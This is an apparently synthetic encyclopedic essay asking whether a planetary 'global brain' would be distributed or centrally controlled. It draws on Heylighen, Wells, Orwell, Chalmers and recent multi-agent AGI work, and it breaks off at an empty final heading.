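# Would a Global Brain Be Non-local? Distributed Planetary Intelligence Compared with a Centralised Controller

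## The global brain idea and what "non-local" can mean

The global brain is the worldwide network of people, computers and communication links, regarded as one system that processes information, learns and solves problems. The idea is older than the internet. Victorian sociologists compared society to a living body, and writers of the 1930s planned a common memory for mankind. Since the 1990s, a small group of researchers has tried to turn the comparison into working models of the World Wide Web. The best known of them is Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies.

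In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen treats the term as a metaphor for a network that is still forming and that, like a brain, makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers ideas. He writes that no individual, organisation or machine controls this network, and that "its knowledge and intelligence are distributed over all its components". If he is right, a global brain would have no single place where it thinks, so nobody could seize that place and give orders from it. This would make it very different from Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel.

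Heylighen defines the global brain as having no controller, so a planetary network with a hidden controller would not count as one. The claim that a global brain has no controller is then true by definition, and no test could show it to be false. It is better to define the global brain by what it does and leave open whether anything controls it.

Heylighen also uses the term in two senses, which he separates in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*. In the narrow sense, the global brain is software that makes the web more intelligent, for instance by strengthening the links between pages that people visit one after another. In the wide sense, it is the whole global community that interacts over the internet, people included. The software only gives advice, which users can ignore, whereas the community can adopt laws, say on carbon dioxide, that everybody has to obey.

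Networked humanity and the software could also differ in structure, because software, unlike humanity, can run in one building. Heylighen considers a shortcut in which one huge database would track all the web's links and their strengths, using data from the browsing of millions of people. He dislikes it because it fits badly with the idea of a distributed brain, and he expects it to serve only for a while. But the design is possible, so even a good argument that networked humanity has no centre would not show that the software has none.

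### From social organism to global brain

The comparison of society to a body goes back to the ancient Greeks. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer developed it in far more detail, and his version combines central and dispersed organisation. In *The Social Organism* (1860), he pointed out that no ruler had commanded Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery. The division of labour grew out of individuals looking after their own welfare, and few people noticed it happening. He compared telegraph wires to nerves. But he also gave society a central brain in Parliament, which he thought averages a nation's many competing interests, roughly as the cerebrum does for a vertebrate.

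He also thought that both animals and societies become more centralised as they develop. In the lower ringed animals, each segment has its own nerve clusters, and if the animal is cut in two, the hind part keeps walking. In higher forms, the front clusters merge into one mass that coordinates the whole body. Spencer saw the same change in feudal lords, who gradually became agents of a king. But he thought that all the members of a society feel, while the society as a whole "has no corporate consciousness", so he held that citizens' lives should not be merged in the life of the whole as the parts of an animal are.

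In the essay *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1937) proposed a Permanent World Encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and microfilm would give any student access to the documents themselves. The essay appeared in the *Encyclopédie Française* in August 1937 and again in his book *World Brain* the next year, according to the bibliography in Monoskop's *H. G. Wells*.

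Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the idea its most mystical form. He called the global network of thoughts, information and communication the noosphere, and expected the Earth to end up "enclosed in a single thinking envelope", an image that suggests no central controller. Yet he also wrote, in a passage quoted by Heylighen, that it was becoming a little more impossible every day "to act or think otherwise than collectively". Such a system could put strong pressure on individuals even if no single part were in charge, so the absence of a controller does not guarantee freedom.

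The name came from Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, whose book appeared in London in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* and in Los Angeles in 1983 as *The Global Brain*. Russell argued that since a simple cell contains about ten billion atoms, excluding its water, and the human cortex about ten billion nerve cells, some ten billion people, tightly but flexibly connected, might also reach a new level of organisation. Heylighen replies that the brain has nearer a hundred billion neurons, which is a little unfair because Russell's figure was for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Heylighen's better objection is that a head count cannot explain how or why a new level of organisation would appear.

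Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, applied Russell's argument to the internet. Russell had treated computers as links between people, but Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted them as processors too. In their analogy, a user together with a workstation corresponded to a nerve cell, and a packet of data to a nerve signal. They predicted a sudden transition once the network had enough nodes, enough connections per node, connections of the right kind and enough activity. They expected the resulting global brain to solve problems "in a decentralized manner".

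But they also looked at how nervous systems evolved, from the diffuse nerve net of the hydra to the human brain and spinal cord, and forecast that the computer network would likewise move towards "a more centralized, brain-like organization". This is a problem for any argument for non-locality that rests on the network's likeness to a brain. No single neuron controls a brain, but the brain is still one organ in one skull, and the rest of the body depends on it.

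In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen published the first of their algorithms for a web that learns from its users. The same year Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which soon included Russell, Mayer-Kress and most others working on the subject. The group, which Heylighen described as a "behind the scenes" steering committee, ran a closed mailing list. The Global Brain Institute was founded in January 2012 at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel to develop a mathematical theory of how information spreads across the internet in a brain-like way.

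### What Big Brother can do

In *1984*, Orwell (1949) gives the rulers of the imaginary superstate Oceania two powers. The first is to see everyone who matters to them. Each Party member's home has a telescreen, which transmits as well as receives. Nobody can tell whether the Thought Police are watching at a given moment, only that they "could plug in your wire whenever they wanted to". The second power is to direct everyone, enforcing "complete obedience to the will of the State" and a uniform opinion on every subject.

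In the novel, the powers to watch and to command reinforce each other, since people obey partly because they may be watched. But either can exist without the other. A snooping neighbour can watch people without commanding them, and a general who has lost all his scouts can still give orders.

Readers less often remember how little of Oceania is concentrated in one place. It has no capital. Nobody has ever seen Big Brother or knows where he is, and a forbidden treatise that the hero reads describes him as merely "the guise in which the Party chooses to exhibit itself". Power lies with an Inner Party of up to six million people, under two per cent of the population, who come from every region. The treatise adds that it does not matter who these people are, provided the hierarchy stays the same. Opponents therefore have no single seat of government or leader to attack.

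So what makes this a centralised controller, if six million scattered people do the controlling? They act as one component. They share a doctrine, information about everybody else flows up to them, and orders flow down. (Even their sight has limits: the police mostly leave the poorest 85 per cent alone and pick out the gifted and dangerous few.)

Advocates say a global brain would have no headquarters and would survive the loss of any one member, but since both are also true of Orwell's Oceania, these features do not distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires asking who observes and who gives orders.

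### Four questions in place of one

In this literature, "non-local" usually means little more than "not in one place". Mayer-Kress and Barczys use "non-local coupling" of computers to mean that machines in different cities can work together on the same data, and they add that the location of the data would stop mattering once delays became short enough. Quantum non-locality, by contrast, refers to correlations between separated particles that no theory of purely local causes can reproduce. The global brain idea does not need it, because people and computers affect each other through ordinary signals that take time to arrive.

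Even in its everyday sense, "non-local" combines four separate questions. The division that follows is this reference's own; the global brain theorists do not draw it.

- *Location*: where are the parts? A map answers this.
- *Dependence*: does the system fail without some one part? The way to find out is to take parts away, one at a time, and see whether the rest still does the job.
- *Sight*: does any part see everything? What counts is the ability to look, as with the telescreen, whether or not anyone is looking now.
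- *Command*: does any part direct the rest? Advice that others are free to ignore is not command. Instructions that they in fact follow are.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, a company might rent out computing power from data centres on four continents. On a map it looks like a global brain. It also does well on dependence if only machines count as parts, because if one building burns down, the other sites take over its work. But a single owner runs every site, and can push the same change to all of them overnight and read any stored data that customers haven't encrypted. If the owner counts as a part, the answer about dependence changes too, because the owner's bankruptcy could shut down every site. What counts as a part is a choice, but the parts have to include firms and governments as well as hardware.

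The reverse case is a single computer that stores an encyclopaedia written by thousands of strangers. Everything is in one place, so if someone unplugs the computer, the encyclopaedia is gone. The computer also holds the whole text, though not a full record of the authors' lives. But it doesn't direct the authors, who each read what earlier ones left and decide what to add. This kind of coordination, through traces in a shared environment, is called stigmergy, and ants do it with scent trails. The computer's owner can veto the whole project by shutting it down, but that power doesn't determine what gets written. It becomes command only if the owner starts to choose which contributions survive.

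A city's camera network with one control room is another combination. The cameras are on every street, but all the pictures go to that room. The network depends completely on the room, because without it nobody would watch the pictures. The staff can see all the public streets, but they have no command over the city as long as they only watch. If they could also send out patrols, close roads and make people comply, the city would have a small Big Brother system with the cameras in the same places.

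The ability to watch everyone need not belong to a single observer either. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, who founded the science of documentation, imagined machinery that would register everything people did as they did it and let anyone look at any part of the record from an armchair. The passage Heylighen quotes includes no one who gives orders, but such a system would leave people no privacy.

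### Copies and shares

Wells was writing two years before a world war and was concerned about destruction. He wrote that his new "cerebrum" for mankind need not be as vulnerable as a human head or heart, because people could copy it photographically. It could be "reproduced exactly and fully, in Peru, China, Iceland, Central Africa", or wherever seemed safe. Wells thought it would then combine "the concentration of a craniate animal and the diffused vitality of an amoeba".

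He describes replication, in which every place has a complete copy. In a distributed system, the places divide the work or the knowledge among them, and none has the whole. Suppose the encyclopaedia fills a thousand reels of film. Ten full copies in ten countries take ten thousand reels, and nine of the copies can be destroyed without the loss of a page. If the ten countries instead divide the original thousand reels equally, each keeps a hundred, and a fire that destroys one country's reels destroys a tenth of the record.

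For sight the advantage is the other way round. A dictator who captures one vault gets everything if the vaults hold copies, and only a tenth if they hold shares. Replication makes a system less dependent on any one site and at the same time multiplies the sites from which somebody could see it all. (A system can also do some of both, and keep each reel in three countries and all the reels in none.)

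Replication also doesn't decentralise control, because someone has to decide what the copies contain if they are to stay identical. In Wells's plan, "competent editors" and educational directors would prepare summaries for schools, and he hoped that "a common ideology" based on the encyclopaedia would dissolve human conflict. He told a congress of documentalists in Paris that the organisation clearly had to be centralised and uniform, even though it needed no single home. Wells was also alarmed by the idea of a "knowledge dictatorship" and wanted individual scholars to keep their independence, but his World Brain still places many distributed copies under central editorial control.

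The same distinction applies to thinking as to storage. If ten computers each work out the whole answer to a problem, they are replicas, and any one of them could do the thinking alone. The thinking is distributed if each computer works out a piece, so that the answer exists only in what they produce together. Heylighen claims that the intelligence belongs to all the components and to none in particular. This requires distributed thinking, which copies of a brain on every continent would not provide.

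## Philosophical arguments about where the intelligence would be

Heylighen argued for distributed thinking most directly in a dispute with David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who works on consciousness. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design even better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, barring a catastrophe or a loss of interest. He argues that this will lead within decades to AI above the human level, which will lead within further decades to AI as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond a mouse.

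Heylighen answered in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. The title refers to an old thought experiment about a brain that a scientist keeps alive in a tank, with no body and no contact with the world. Heylighen thought that an AI improving itself inside a computer would be in much the same position. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

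1. Intelligence needs rich interaction with the world.
2. An isolated program lacks such interaction.
3. The network of people, computers and other devices has it.
4. So superhuman intelligence will arise in that network, and in no single component of it.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that an isolated program will never have superhuman intelligence. A program that controls robots and talks to millions of users isn't isolated, but it is still a single component. Heylighen needs a further premise, perhaps that intelligence grows with interaction and that the whole network always interacts more than any part does. The network does have at least as much contact with the world as each of its parts, but whether that makes it more intelligent depends on how well the parts can pass on what they learn.

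### Does intelligence need the world?

In his reply, Chalmers did not dispute the first premise. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, he wrote, engineers can build them in by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. The simulation would take more computing power but leave his argument otherwise intact. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values would slow an AI's self-improvement. Chalmers found this intriguing, but the only reason he could find for it was that values need a rich environment, which an AI could also have.

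Chalmers (2024) later attacked Heylighen's premise itself in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He takes up the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown in mid-air, sees nothing and cannot feel his own limbs, yet would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, or even mental images. It could not fully grasp *red* or *dancing*, but it could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers finds nothing that rules out such a being in principle. That doesn't mean anyone could build one, and he thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. Heylighen's premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about how intelligence develops than about what intelligence is.

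Even during development, a system may learn a lot from a little indirect contact with the world. Chalmers reports that a text-only version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did as well or nearly as well on law school exams and similar tests as a version that also took in images. Studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on text can learn almost the same relations between colours as one that has processed images. These systems still depend on second-hand contact with the world, but that contact can end once people have written down what they saw, because a machine can learn from the text in their absence.

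Philosophers distinguish between what causes an ability and what constitutes it. A child who grew up without language or company would not become a physicist, but a physicist alone on an island can still solve an equation in her own head. Heylighen's premises show only that people need society to develop the ability to think, which does not support his conclusion about location, because that conclusion requires society to be part of the thinking itself.

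The premise that the network has rich interaction with the world also has a weakness, because each person perceives and handles things in great detail but passes on only a little of it, usually in words. The two halves of a human brain exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, while two people on the telephone exchange a few words a second. A commenter on the web page for Heylighen's Montreal talk, *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), asked whether a global brain could perceive anything. A few words are enough to convey a price or a flood warning. But billions of people who each have rich experience and share little of it don't obviously form one system with rich experience.

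Heylighen nevertheless made the conclusion more ambitious in *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013, published in a book in 2014). He repeats that superhuman intelligence "will not be centralized in a single AI system" but will belong to all the people and artefacts that the internet connects. He predicts that within a few decades it will have practical versions of the attributes of God: it will know everything needed to solve our problems, be available anywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Along the way, he warns, failures could cascade through an over-connected network, "psychological parasites" could make people lose touch with reality, passive living could erode human abilities, and there could be a conservative backlash. He suggests a "global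 immune system" as a precaution.

These attributes come from extrapolating trends, and the argument about the vat lends them little support. Benevolence does not follow from the others, because a network could know and supply everything and still serve the interests of whoever ran it. If the network achieved the promised omniscience, anyone anywhere could draw on all its knowledge, so somebody could see everything even if no single machine stored it.

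### The homunculus

Heylighen also argues from the structure of the brain. Many people picture the mind as a small person inside the head who watches what the senses deliver and gives orders to the muscles. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* compares this small person, or homunculus, to an air traffic controller who follows planes on a radar screen and directs the pilots. This picture explains one mind by another, since the homunculus would need a mind too, with a second homunculus inside it, and so on without end. The solution, on this account, is to stop searching for a "seat of the soul" and treat the mind as a property of the whole network of connections.

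Heylighen also calls the inner controller a fallacy. In the brain, he writes, "decision making is fully distributed". Many processes run in parallel, sometimes supporting each other and sometimes competing to be the temporary focus of attention. He describes the global brain's intelligence as distributed too.

The regress argument rules out a controller as intelligent as the mind it is supposed to explain, but a simpler controller causes no regress. A thermostat, for example, controls a heating system without needing another controller inside it. The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep below the cortex, seem to play a similar role in the brain, letting one action through to the muscles and holding back its competitors. This is a central role, even if it requires no understanding. The regress argument therefore doesn't show that a mind must be fully distributed.

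The homunculus is a fallacy as a theory of the mind because it leads to a regress, but the regress does not arise for a planet. Explaining the movements of planes over London by pointing to a control tower is not circular, because the controllers are people, and explaining how people think is a separate task. In the same way, saying that the Inner Party runs Oceania would be a fair description of a dictatorship.

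### A prediction and its outcome

In 2012 Heylighen also predicted that stand-alone AI would not catch up with the networked collective of people and machines. Companies have since built large language models, programs that learn to predict text from much of what people have put on the web, and these have become general problem-solvers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists some recent results. AI systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

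On one reading, this refutes Heylighen, because the ability is now in a single model, which is a large file of numbers. A company can run the model in one building, and it would keep answering questions even if the rest of the internet shut down.

On the other reading, Heylighen was right, because the ability came from the collective. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call every parameter of a language model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". Billions of people wrote, argued and corrected each other, and the model learned from the record. Heylighen's premise would lead us to expect that nobody could build a general problem-solver by isolating a program from human culture, and nobody has.

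The first reading better explains where the intelligence is. A scholar's intelligence is in the scholar, even if everything they learned came from a library. The success of language models confirms Heylighen's claim about where intelligence comes from but counts against his claim about where it is located.

Evans and colleagues also base an argument for collective intelligence on what happens inside individual models. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that models which reason at length before answering do so partly by simulating a debate, in which they ask and answer questions, shift perspective and reconcile conflicting views. This behaviour increased when the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, and models first trained on dialogues then improved faster than those first trained on monologues. Evans and colleagues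 conclude that the way to build more powerful AI is through richer social systems rather than "a single colossal oracle". But the result also supports the opposite conclusion, because if one model can hold the debate internally, good reasoning may need a social form without needing more than one machine or owner.

A network that includes the best AI can solve whatever that AI can solve, so a defender of Heylighen could still say that the collective is ahead. But by this measure no AI could ever overtake the collective, so the prediction is informative only if one compares the AI with the people and machines that remain when it is left out. On that comparison the models have won some contests, since they settled some questions that mathematicians with access to the whole web had not, though people still chose the questions. These wins don't show that AI will beat large human organisations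 across the board, which is roughly how Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence. They treat it as still to come.

A model also doesn't have to stay in one building. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could keep falling at least fourfold a year. After ten years of that, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand, which small firms and private individuals could afford. There would then be complete copies of the model in thousands of places, like Wells's microfilms. This would be replicated intelligence, whereas Heylighen's claim was about distributed intelligence.

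### Superintelligence as a society

The view that advanced intelligence is collective has gained new supporters. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because they have capabilities that individual humans lack. Like Heylighen, he thinks that cutting a digital system off from people harms it. He said that without their feedback it becomes dangerous, and that it is of little use because it takes no part in production.

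Weyl's examples show that groups can achieve what no member could, but not that such groups lack a centre, since corporations have chief executives and some religions have popes. One of his cases is Kaizen, a postwar Japanese system in which factory workers received selected information about the rest of the production process and used it to improve their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, he explained, so "you have to take a bet" on which information matters most. In a factory, managers usually make that choice, so they control what each worker gets to see even though the whole workforce contributes to the improvements.

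The most detailed recent version comes from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one system from one developer. Tomašev and colleagues think it might instead emerge as a "patchwork" of AI agents with complementary skills, each of which falls short of general intelligence. Their reason is largely economic. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and progress then comes from sending each job to the right agent.

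They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs code to find trends in them, and A writes the summary. No single agent could have produced the report, so the ability is distributed in the strict sense. But A hands out the work and puts the results together. On a small scale this is a centralised controller, and the group would fail without it unless another agent could take over. The same paper allows for a patchwork with no such orchestrator, in which agents find each other directly and borrow or buy the skills they lack. It could even include people, who would do narrow tasks while the AI agents set the goals. (That is nearly the reverse of the software that Heylighen described, which only advises.)

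Tomašev and colleagues also mention an advantage of AI agents that could make such a system more centralised. A human manager can deal with only so many people, which is one reason large organisations have layers of middle management. A coordinating AI agent could in principle communicate with every other agent directly, and all of them might be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues present this as a reason to expect strong collective intelligence, but it is equally a reason to expect that one agent could run a very large collective. They would also look for the formation of stable groups of closely connected agents, or "intelligence cores", as a sign of emerging AGI. If such cores appeared, the intelligence would belong to some components much more than to others.

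A related argument starts from the fact that no single model leads on every test. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) treats this as evidence that enlarging one model will not be enough and that researchers should work on systems of many agents. It is fair evidence that a mixture of models can beat any one of them, but one company could own the whole mixture and run it in a single data centre, so the argument does not particularly support a planetary brain. Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, does argue for a planetary brain. He expects early AGI systems to join groups of humans and simpler AI programs in one network, and thinks this network, rather than any single system in it, will become superintelligent.

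### Whether a collective is a mind

So far, this report has treated intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Some critics accept that a collective can solve problems but deny that it therefore has a mind. In the discussion of the Montreal talk, one of them asked whether a collective can have a migraine. Heylighen had described a mind as something that pursues goals, tackles challenges and emerges from the interaction of simpler agents. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that a toy robot can pursue goals by itself, and that having a mind means feeling.

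Heylighen replied by defining feeling as a readiness for what may come next, combined with a judgement of whether that would be good or bad. He thought a global brain could have this, and as a rough example he cited his former student Johan Bollen's finding that a positive mood on Twitter predicts a rise in share prices. A commenter answered that a mind needs *felt* readiness, which the definition leaves out. Heylighen ended by saying that science always describes from outside what a subject experiences from inside, so no theory of feeling could itself be a feeling. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help decide which systems have inner experience. The Twitter result can be explained without collective feeling, because cheerful investors who each buy a few more shares would produce the same pattern.

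The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has tried to make it harder to dismiss collective minds. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he imagines aliens whose brains consist of parts that can separate and still communicate by signals. Most people who think that consciousness comes from the organisation of matter would grant that such aliens are conscious. But the United States also consists of separate parts that exchange enormous amounts of information, and as a whole it pursues aims, keeps track of itself and reacts to threats. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, so a reader can also take it as a reason to doubt materialism or to look for a relevant difference between the aliens and the country. The United States has a president and a capital, but even if a country could be conscious, we could not infer from its consciousness whether it had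 a central government.

Another defence does not require feeling and points to thinking that already takes place outside single heads. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the American cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins described how a navy team works out a ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship measure the direction of landmarks. Another sailor writes the figures down, and another draws them as lines on a chart, where the crossing point gives the position. The team and its instruments do the calculation together, and no member carries out all of it. This is a good answer to the claim that a computation must have a single location. Although the thinking is distributed, command stays with the captain, who reads the result off the chart and orders a change of course.

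In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and Chalmers himself described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory. They argued that if the notebook does the job of memory, it counts as part of his mind. Heylighen could not easily use this argument against Chalmers, who claims only that *some* thinking includes tools in this way. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers points out that the comparison between notebook and memory assumes that some other thinking happens entirely inside the head.

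Otto's case also raises a question about the global brain that a commenter on the Montreal talk put to Heylighen. Heylighen had said that a laptop has no goals of its own and only extends our minds, as a telescope extends our eyesight. The commenter asked why the same would not be true of the whole web. If it were, there would be billions of extended minds, each with a person at its centre, which overlap because they share tools, and no further mind that belongs to the planet. This is probably the best description of the web as people used it in 2014, but it fits less well where AI agents pass tasks to each other without a person in between. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, look for a "radically non-dualist" basis for distributed cognition, and Heylighen has written that no strict separation exists between body, mind and world. Taken literally, that would make it impossible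 to count minds or say where one is, which would undermine every account of where the intelligence is, including Heylighen's.

### One planet, no rivals

Bruce Edmonds, a researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, doubted that a planet could grow a brain. He explained why in an abstract for a July 2001 workshop in Brussels, which the Global Brain Institute has kept. Brains evolved because animals that had them did better than rivals that didn't. This kind of evolution requires units that copy themselves with variations, and an environment that selects among them as wholes. The internet as a whole has no such rivals. Selection within it favours parts that are good at sustaining themselves, and Edmonds argued that this can make the whole work slightly worse. Selection among whole organisms improves how the whole works, sacrificing some of the interests of the parts. He concluded that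 the internet as a whole cannot become a global brain, though parts of it could become brains.

Heylighen (2007) applies a different test in *The Global Superorganism*, counting global society as a living system because it is a network that produces its own components. That may make it alive in some sense, but it doesn't answer Edmonds's objection, because a system can keep replacing its parts without becoming more intelligent.

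A better reply is that brains also learn during a lifetime, by strengthening connections that prove useful, and that a network could do the same with its links. Edmonds could answer that the brain judges usefulness by signals such as hunger and pain, which came from earlier selection among animals. But engineers can also supply the standard. They score a language model's output and adjust the whole model to improve the score, without needing a population of rivals. So Edmonds was wrong if he meant that only evolution can produce intelligence. His 2001 forecast about the internet has held up much better, and it was closer to what happened than Heylighen's 2012 forecast. Edmonds expected parts of the internet to become distinct units that could replicate reliably, and thought that users' information needs would drive their evolution. AI models fit this description quite well. Companies copy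 them exactly, vary them from one version to the next and withdraw those that too few people want.

If the planet as a whole is to learn, something has to replace the engineers' score, and Heylighen proposes that each user supply the replacement. In his model, a link between two people or devices grows stronger only if the receiver benefits, and the collective aim is just to satisfy as many individual needs as possible. When a commenter in Montreal raised spam and "collective stupidity", Heylighen answered that people get no benefit from spam and will trust its sender less. The great attraction of his model is that no central authority decides what counts as success. But it relies on selection among parts, which is what worried Edmonds. A false rumour that entertains everyone who receives it would strengthen every link it travelled along.

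## Arguments about who would be in control

Heylighen wants a global brain to learn without a central authority, but comparing society to a single organism makes many people think of a dictatorship. He has been answering this objection since at least March 2000, when he wrote *The superorganism* for Principia Cybernetica Web. Some critics fear a Big Brother who would use the network to watch and command everyone. Others fear a collective with no ruler, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, half-machine beings who think alike and have no will of their own.

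### Mutual dependence and feedback

Heylighen argues that global integration makes organisations depend on each other, so each finds it harder to dominate the rest. He expects dictators and robber barons to lose freedom, and ordinary people to gain it. He suggests this is why the United States, as the most powerful country, so distrusts the United Nations.

But two parties can depend on each other very unequally. A small shop may need a search engine to bring it customers, while the search engine would lose almost nothing if the shop closed. Heylighen points to the backwardness of pariah states such as North Korea to explain why few countries would stay outside the global system. This example counts against him, because if exclusion does that much harm, anyone with the power to expel members can make them obey. He even expects global competition to leave fewer suppliers of each product, and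 perhaps a worldwide monopoly in some markets, such as computer operating systems.

Heylighen thinks that outsourcing will make up for this loss of diversity by creating more kinds of specialised firm. A hospital that used to do its own cleaning can hire a cleaning firm, which also works for other hospitals and is subordinate to none of them. The managers sensibly leave the methods to the firm, but they still decide which rooms to clean and how clean they should be. A government could likewise let its citizens choose their own methods while setting all their goals. Heylighen also expects hierarchies to become flatter, but a flatter hierarchy isn't necessarily weaker, since the flattest possible one has a single ruler directly above everyone else.

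Heylighen also argues that totalitarian states were nothing like the system he has in mind, because they lacked feedback, which is information about the results of one action that helps correct the next. Here he follows Valentin Turchin, a cyberneticist and Soviet dissident. Soviet planners gave orders from the top with little regard for the effects. They could not work out how many shoes people needed, and the waste helped bring the system down.

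This may explain why the Soviet Union planned badly, but a central controller can also receive feedback. A thermostat, for example, gets feedback, and it alone switches the boiler on. A dictator with sensors in every shop and phone would learn far more about the effects of his orders than Soviet planners did, and might therefore rule more efficiently. The Soviet system also had a rival. According to Heylighen, the Cold War put the less successful bloc under growing pressure to open up to the more successful one. He thinks the global brain is very unlikely to split into rival systems, so a badly run one would not face that pressure.

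### Diversity

Heylighen responds to the fear that a global brain would resemble the Borg by arguing that a collective whose members all thought alike would be no smarter than one person. Even ants have to stray sometimes, because a colony that kept to its existing trails would starve once the food there ran out. He cites a simulation by N. Johnson in which groups found better solutions the more their members' approaches differed. He adds that people dislike the comparison with ants mainly because insects are dumb rather than because they live in colonies, since a solitary cockroach is no freer than a termite.

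The argument shows that diversity would make a collective more intelligent, but not that the collective will be diverse. Someone would have to protect the dissenters, and Heylighen himself describes a process that works against them. When people choose between options of similar value, they tend to pick the one they meet most often, so fast global communication soon leaves a single standard. He offers this as a reason why the world won't split into rival blocs. People who all use one video format can still disagree about politics, but the same process could favour whichever opinion is already most common.

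A system can also encourage diverse methods without allowing diverse aims. A secret police force, for example, benefits from having officers with varied skills who all hunt the same dissidents. Heylighen writes that the global organism should let individuals develop freely in order to "maximize its own control over its environment". On this reasoning, people's freedom is a means to the system's success, and is safe only as long as it contributes to that success.

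A related worry is that software which promotes popular links will bury minority views. In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen answers that the software only adds suggestions and leaves the author's own links in place. Each community also shapes the links on the sites it uses, so people with unusual interests, such as Trotskyites and researchers in quantum gravity, could find each other more easily. This would do less for anyone who wants to reach outsiders. Heylighen says a brain can attend to no more than a few dozen messages a day, so a suggestion that gets attention displaces something else.

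### Privacy and the wishes of users

Heylighen argues that a learning network does not need information about what any individual does. To connect two websites, it needs only the number of people who visited both. A web server would record that some user X went from page A to page B, but not who X was. For personal recommendations, the software would use a profile that stays on the user's own computer. He compares this to digital cash, which certifies a payment without revealing where the money came from.

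This answers the objection that such a network has to spy on its users, but it shows only that designers can avoid spying. Heylighen admits that there was not yet an agreed standard for making the data anonymous, and that many firms collected information about their users. Firms can use a record of who bought what to sell things, even if the learning algorithm doesn't need it. Totals can also identify people when the groups are small. For example, if a village has only one doctor, statistics on what the village's doctors read describe that one person.

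People have more to lose as they become more closely connected. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen looks forward to wearable computers that recognise gestures, facial expressions and perhaps emotions, and to direct links between brains and the web. He believes that as people and firms become more capable, others will need to monitor them less. Yet he also writes that events in one country now affect many others, so organisations must keep track of more of what happens elsewhere. He adds that international crime and terrorism call for global control mechanisms.

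His most ambitious reply is that the global brain "is controlled by all the people that are part of it" and would cease to exist if they stopped using it. He models this control on the market. When a product runs short, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. The market regulates supply much as a thermostat regulates temperature, with the combined demand of all consumers acting as the setting.

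But demand depends on money as well as wishes, so a rich person influences it more than a poor one. A market can also contain a monopoly, whose owner has a large influence on what people can buy. Users can shut the network down only if they leave together. Anyone who leaves alone loses the benefits, and Heylighen predicts that those who stay out will have to join or be left behind.

He recognises some of these limits. Markets have booms and busts and ignore pollution, and because a market reacts as a whole, only something outside it, such as a government, can steer it. For the global brain he proposes a "supranational, regulating body representing all users", like the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops the web's technical standards. The proposed body could change the network's standards and add safeguards to its algorithms. He even argues for centralisation in general. A cell keeps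 its instructions together in its DNA, which lets evolution try out new forms of organisation through small changes, and voters can replace a bad government but not a bad global market. He also grants that political, scientific, legal and commercial institutions already make many of society's decisions.

Heylighen's superorganism has centralised parts, and one of them, the regulator, could rewrite the rules for everybody. That power is a form of command, even if the regulator seldom uses it. A regulator that answered to all users would be nothing like Big Brother, but because the system would still have a centre, people's safety would depend on how they chose and dismissed the regulator.

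Other writers on the global brain doubt the users would stay in charge. Heylighen insists the global brain is not autonomous, whereas Goertzel expected the web to grow within a couple of decades into a "largely autonomous, globally distributed intelligent system". According to the slide *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, the global brain's largest nodes will eventually have to be machines, and their size will give them a strong influence on the global brain's values.

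### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

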